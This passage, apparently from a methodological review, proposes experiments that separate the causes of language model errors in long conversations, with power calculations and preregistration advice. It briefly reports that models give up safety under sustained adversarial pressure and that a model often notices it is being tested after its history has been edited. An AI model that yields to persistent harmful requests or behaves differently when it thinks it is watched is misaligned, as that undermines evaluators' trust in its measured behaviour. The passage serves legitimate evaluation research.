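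This test is more lenient than the trading simulation because nobody pressed the agents to build something else, and almost any sensible edit to a game serves the goal of building it. An agent could score 100% on it while forgetting a detail of the specification, and even the best agent earned only 64.7 out of 100 when the researchers tested whether the games worked as specified. The results show that current agents can stay on an uncontested task for hours, but not how they would respond to a thousand steps of persuasion or to a weaker agent's bad history.

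Agents can also stop too soon. *Push Your Agent* (2026) tests whether agents keep working until they have verifiably completed a requested number of items, and finds that even stronger agents still struggle when the number is high. A higher number gives an agent more chances to stop early, so this result could occur even if the risk of stopping were the same at every item.

Failures in very long runs aren't necessarily related to the length of the context, either. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model falls into a loop in some runs and rarely recovers. These breakdowns show no clear relation to the context filling up.

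The same survey warns that condensing an agent's history can erase a rule without notice. If the agent then breaks that rule, it can look like drift even though the rule was no longer in the context. Researchers who study long runs therefore need to save the exact text the model received at each step and check that the goal was still in it.

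## An experiment that could tell the explanations apart

A researcher who saves the exact text a model receives can also edit it and see what changes. Few studies have done this to separate the possible causes of decline. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews the evidence that errors lead to more errors and finds that it is mostly observational and that Sinha and colleagues' rewritten histories come closest to an experiment. A single experiment could test the main explanations together, mostly with methods from earlier studies.

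### One probe at several depths

The quantity to estimate is the change in the error rate on the same probe when only its depth changes. A probe is a fixed test item, and its depth is the turn at which the model receives it. Let $Y_{ij}(t)$ be 1 if the model gets probe $i$ wrong at turn $t$ of run $j$, and 0 if it gets it right. The effect of depth is then

$$\Delta(t) = E\bigl[\,Y_{ij}(t) - Y_{ij}(1)\,\bigr]$$

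where $E$ is the average over probes and runs. If $\Delta(200)$ is 0.005, the model makes five more errors per 1,000 probes at turn 200 than at turn 1.

Suppose the model works for an online pharmacy. Its opening instruction contains a price list and a rule that only the customer who placed an order may hear that order's details. A script then asks 200 questions about prices, each with one right answer. The probes are more price questions and requests for order details. Everything the model needs is in the opening instruction or the probe, so information arriving in pieces can't affect the result.

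At turns 1, 10, 50 and 200, the software saves the context and makes copies of it. Each copy receives one probe in place of the next scripted question. The software records the reply and discards the copy, and the main run continues without the probe or reply in its context. If the probes were asked in the main run, a probe at turn 200 would follow all the earlier ones, and the model might repeat its previous answers or confuse similar items.

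A computer assigns probes to depths at random, so late probes are no harder on average than early ones. If the budget allows, the researcher can ask the same probe at all four depths, since no branch affects another. Every run lasts 200 turns whatever the model says, so the sample is the same at every depth.

The result still depends on the conversations used. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) similarly explains that randomizing messages within a conversation identifies their effect only for the histories in which the randomization took place. A thousand runs of one pharmacy script would provide little evidence about tutoring or software development, so the study needs many scripts on different subjects.

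### Seven histories

By turn 200, the context is longer, the instruction is further away, and the history contains the model's mistakes. To separate these possible causes, the researcher asks the late probes after several versions of the history, called arms. The table shows, for each arm and each cause, whether the error rate should be higher at turn 200 than at turn 1 if that cause acts alone.

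| What comes before the probe | Amount of text | Distance from the instruction | Mistakes in the history | Many separate messages | What the user wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The natural history | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| The same history with its mistakes corrected | Rise | Rise | No rise | Rise | Rise |
| Filler text, with the same number and length of messages | Rise | Rise | No rise | Rise | No rise |
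| The same text in one message | Rise | Rise | Smaller rise | No rise | Rise |
| The natural history, with the instruction repeated near the end | Rise | No rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |
| A fresh start with a neutral summary | No rise | No rise | No rise | No rise | No rise |
| The history of another, more accurate model | Rise | Rise | Smaller rise | Rise | Rise |

If the error rate per step is constant, no arm shows a rise, even though long runs still fail more often than short ones.

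Several causes will probably operate at once, so the size of each difference matters. Suppose the error rate is 1% at turn 1 and 3% at turn 200 of the natural history, but 2% at turn 200 with the mistakes corrected and 1.5% with filler. Correcting the mistakes removes one of the two extra percentage points, and replacing everything else with filler removes another half point. The remaining half point must come from the amount of text, the distance or the number of messages, which other arms can separate. The effects may not simply add, though, because a long context might make old mistakes harder to ignore.

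Each edit can introduce its own problem. Corrected replies should be as long as the originals. The model's mistakes also must not have changed any files or databases, because the corrected history would then be false. In the one-message arm, the old replies become quotations, so the model may be less likely to imitate them. Repeating an instruction may also emphasize it, so any arm that does this needs a turn-1 comparison that repeats it too.

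Filler with any content can distract a model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, and most of the answers that followed were about the trip. Kaplan set that test aside and used repeated dots or a repeated sentence instead. A study of long conversations should use more than one kind of filler and check that the replies address the probe.

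The researcher can also run the arms that keep the user's messages with two scripts, one neutral and one in which the user keeps pressing for something the model should refuse. Combining every history with every script gives a factorial design, which shows whether the effect of one cause depends on another. Neergaard and colleagues used a small version of this design when they varied both conversation length and the type of earlier turns.

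The second script matters for safety claims. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), safety fell as a simulated user pursued a harmful goal over many turns. The researchers attribute this to sustained persistence rather than to the number of turns alone. Safety sometimes fell even when the measured pressure was not increasing, but pressure could still be the cause because the earlier pressure remained in the context. If only the insistent script produced a rise, length alone would not explain it.

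### Recovery after a reset or a reminder

The fresh start has the same entry in every column of the table because it removes the long text, the distance, the mistakes, the separate messages and the user's words all at once. Recovery after a reset therefore shows that something in the history did harm, but not what. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* reports that combining a conversation into one request fully recovered the loss for some systems that search documents before answering. This result has a similar limitation, because combining the messages both gathers the scattered details and shortens the text.

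Seeing a reminder work also doesn't show what caused the errors, because the same reminder can counteract different problems. In Serval's preregistered follow-ups to the ledger experiment, repeating the correct count before every message prevented the errors that irrelevant text had caused. It also corrected the model within two steps when a wrong number had been planted in its history.

A failed remedy is more informative than a successful one. If the model does no better with the instruction right next to the probe, distance is unlikely to be the main cause. If a fresh start doesn't help either, the researcher should check whether the summary left something out or the late probes were harder after all.

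Some recoveries are also due to luck. Li and colleagues took 237 conversations that had gone worse than the single-message version of the same task and replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged". They then replayed the user's messages and let the model write new replies. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of the conversations. On tasks graded right or wrong, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of conversations.

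But each conversation had about six chances to improve. If rerunning a failed conversation without any change succeeded 10% of the time, about 47% of conversations would succeed at least once in six reruns. This is plausible because results varied even at the lowest randomness setting. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the most effective replacements at that setting, the three runs differed in 17 cases in whether the replacement helped, hurt or made no difference. Unchanged reruns would show how much of the recovery to expect by chance.

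The average effect is also more informative than a count of conversations that improved. When Li and colleagues replaced all the earlier replies, 303 of 595 failures became successes, but 195 of 1,329 successes became failures.

### Checks on the measurement

Each harmful probe needs a harmless partner that differs in one detail. In the pharmacy, a customer might ask where a neighbour's order is in the harmful probe and where their own is in the harmless one. The researcher can then calculate d′ and c, which separate a loss of ability from a changed readiness to refuse. The researcher should use a pilot test to select pairs on which the model makes enough errors of both kinds, perhaps 5% to 20%. If nearly every reply is perfect, small changes can't be detected. In one of Kaplan's comparisons, 97% of the replies already had the top mark on a seven-point scale.

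The results also need a category for replies that neither answer nor refuse. Kaplan gave a small reasoning model a history of 100 medical questions with harmful answers, written as if the model had given them. It never gave a harmful answer to the new medical questions it answered, so a study that dropped the missing replies would have found no effect. But it left 46 of 240 questions unanswered, compared with none after a history of correct answers.

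A program should grade the replies where possible. If a model has to grade them, its input should omit the turn number and the experimental arm, and people should check its accuracy separately for early and late replies.

The researcher should run one arm twice to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed. Kaplan did this with 40 versions of two models. On one set of probes, the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, about as many as chance would produce. But readings of the same model on different servers varied by up to about 3 percentage points, six times as much as a rise from 1% to 1.5%. The software should therefore send the probes from every arm and depth to the same servers in random order.

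The study also needs to include a known effect to check that it can detect a real change. Kaplan, for example, trained models on known proportions of bad medical advice. In a conversation, the researcher could plant the same wrong answer to a probe several times in the history, a method that misled all the models Nam and colleagues tested. If the study fails to detect even this effect, a null result in the other arms means little. The large replications of ego depletion lacked an agreed check of this kind, and psychologists still argue over whether the first task depleted anyone.

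### How many probes the study needs

Small differences between rare errors take a lot of data to detect. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, the number of independent probes needed at each depth is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates.

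| Error rate at turn 1 | Error rate at turn 200 | Independent probes per depth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 1% | 3% | about 770 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |

The first and last rows both describe a rise of one half, but the last needs less than a tenth as many probes. Harder probes therefore save a lot of money, although an effect on hard questions may not carry over to easy ones.

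These figures assume that the probes are independent. Probes in branches of the same run are not, because they share a history, and a run that has gone badly wrong may cause errors on many of them. If each run supplies $m$ probes at a given depth, the researcher has to multiply the number of probes by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ measures how much more alike the results are within a run than between runs. It is 0 if sharing a run makes no difference and 1 if all the probes in a run succeed or fail together. With 20 probes per run and $\rho = 0.05$, the multiplier is 1.95, so the study needs about 15,100 probes from 755 runs. With 100 probes per run, it needs about 46,000 probes but still 460 runs. However many probes each run has, the study needs at least about 390 runs.

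This correction can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error on one reading test. A researcher would need about nine times as many questions to make up for that. *evalci* (2026) describes free software that calculates clustered standard errors and the power of a planned test.

Asking the same probes in the same runs at both depths can reduce the number needed, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question for this reason. If two-thirds of the probes that fail at turn 1 also fail at turn 200, a study could detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5% with about 3,700 pairs instead of 7,700 probes at each depth. These figures ignore the clustering.

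Asking one probe many times helps less, because it reduces the noise in the model's answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of probes. Miller also advises against turning down the model's randomness to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under study and can make the estimate less precise.

At 300 tokens per turn, a probe at turn 200 follows about 60,000 tokens, so the 7,700 probes in each long arm would require the model to process about 460 million tokens. Servers can reduce this total by processing a shared history once and reusing the intermediate results for every probe that branches from it.

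### Testing for a negligible effect

If the study finds no significant difference, it may have had too few probes to detect one. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence, compared 162 conversations of at most six turns with 38 longer ones. It found no significant difference for any of 11 models after correcting for the number of tests, and interpreted this as evidence that length was roughly unrelated to quality. It also acknowledged that 38 conversations gave it little power to detect a modest effect. The longest conversation had only 11 turns, and a separate analysis did find that one measure declined within conversations.

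To show that an effect is negligible, the researcher has to decide in advance how large a change would matter, which is called the margin. An equivalence test then combines two tests, one to rule out a rise of that size and one to rule out a fall. If each is run at the 5% level, both are ruled out when the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

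Suppose the margin is half a percentage point. In a study with 500 independent probes per depth, the model makes five errors at turn 1 and six at turn 200. The difference isn't significant, but its 90% interval runs from about −0.9 to 1.3 points, so the error rate could have more than doubled. In a study with 7,700 probes per depth, the model makes 77 errors at turn 1 and 85 at turn 200. The interval is about −0.2 to 0.4 points, which lies inside the margin.

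If depth has no effect and the error rate is 1%, a study needs about 6,800 independent probes per depth for an 80% chance of passing this test. The margin of half a percentage point may be too wide for dangerous replies, since it would allow the error rate to rise from 1% to 1.5%, but halving it would quadruple the number of probes needed.

Kaplan used the same method for the planted medical histories. Compared with correct examples, harmful examples changed the model's answers to questions about self-interest by at most 2.5 points in either direction. This bound is more useful than "no significant difference", although Kaplan did not set the reference margins before measuring.

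### Fixing the plan in advance

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) used 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring to show how much selective reporting could change the result. Anchoring is the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates towards it. By varying the model, the prompt, the questions and the treatment of outliers, a researcher could report strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse effect.

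Vaccaro proposes that researchers publish their plan before collecting data, as many psychologists now do. The plan would list the exact model versions and prompts, the main outcome, and the rules for handling refusals and unreadable replies. Researchers would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. They could still adapt the study if they wrote down the rule for changing it first. For example, they might switch to a harder set of probes if the pilot error rate is below 5%.

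Horton and colleagues argued in 2023 that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it easy to try many versions of an experiment and disclose only one. Vaccaro has the better argument, because although cheap experiments are easy to repeat, anyone who repeats the published version will get the same selected result.

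A researcher can make the plan more credible by registering it before the test model is released. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) piloted its protocol on 14 models, registered it on March 25, 2026, and then ran it on six models released later. The first of these, Grok 4.20, was the main test. The same approach would suit a study of long conversations, since critics often object that such studies use outdated models.

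Preregistered plans can also contain mistakes or not be followed. Serval registered a test for independent groups, although its two arms used the same random seeds, and reported the mistake along with the correct paired test. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered medical benchmark, planned to exclude empty replies but scored them as harmful omissions in one analysis. It disclosed this and noted that GPT-5.2's result would not have been significant under the original rule. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) had a stricter policy, under which any recorded deviation made all of a study's claims "descriptive only".

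Official guidance covers the statistics better than it covers long conversations. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, published a draft guide to automated tests, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The following month, its *New Report* introduced statistical models that separate accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to conversations, so a claim about conversations in general needs a wider confidence interval than a claim about the scripts in the study.

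In July 2026, nine countries and the European Union issued joint guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It recommends power analysis and checking automated graders against human judgement. But it leaves out long agent tasks and tests of how models tend to behave, the two areas where most claims of degradation arise.

Some reporting standards now cover preregistration. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reports on chemical and biological risks, gives full credit only if developers state whether they registered in advance how they would interpret the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a similar question about a test's design.

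Serval's follow-ups appear to be the closest thing to a preregistered study of interaction length, and they come from one author. No group of laboratories appears to have run a shared protocol on long interactions. The ego depletion replications are a good model for such a study, if the teams first agree on what counts as a fair test.

### Real conversations

The drawback of this much control is that a model may behave differently in an artificial conversation. Kaplan found that the reasoning model mentioned being tested on 11% to 15% of probes without a planted history, 39% after 100 correct medical exchanges and 75% after 100 harmful ones. These counts were exploratory, but they suggest that the edited history can itself reveal to the model that it is being tested.

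A script also leaves out the user's reactions. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a real user might have written something else if the model had replied differently. Suppose a model's answers gradually become vaguer, which makes people angrier, and their anger makes the answers worse. A fixed script would miss most of this feedback. Simulated users can react, but not always as people do, and OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol differed between simulated and real users.

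The experiment should therefore also use logs of real conversations. With users' consent and their personal details removed, the researcher can copy a long conversation up to turns 10, 50 and 200 and add the same probes to each copy. Users never see the replies to the probes. Only some people talk to a chatbot for 200 turns, so the researcher should compare depths within the same conversations. The researcher can also correct the model's mistakes in these histories or repeat the instruction, as in the scripted runs.

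Human-written replies can serve as a further control. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), ratings of human-written replies rose slightly over the conversation while ratings of a model's replies fell. If the raters had simply become harsher, both should have fallen. A change in the raters is therefore an unlikely cause of the fall in the model's ratings, though this comparison doesn't explain what did cause it.

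If probes show a rise in real conversations but not in scripted ones, real users probably do something that the script leaves out. They may argue, change the subject, or disclose something that ought to change the answer. The researcher can look for these differences in the logs, add one to the script, and rerun the experiment.
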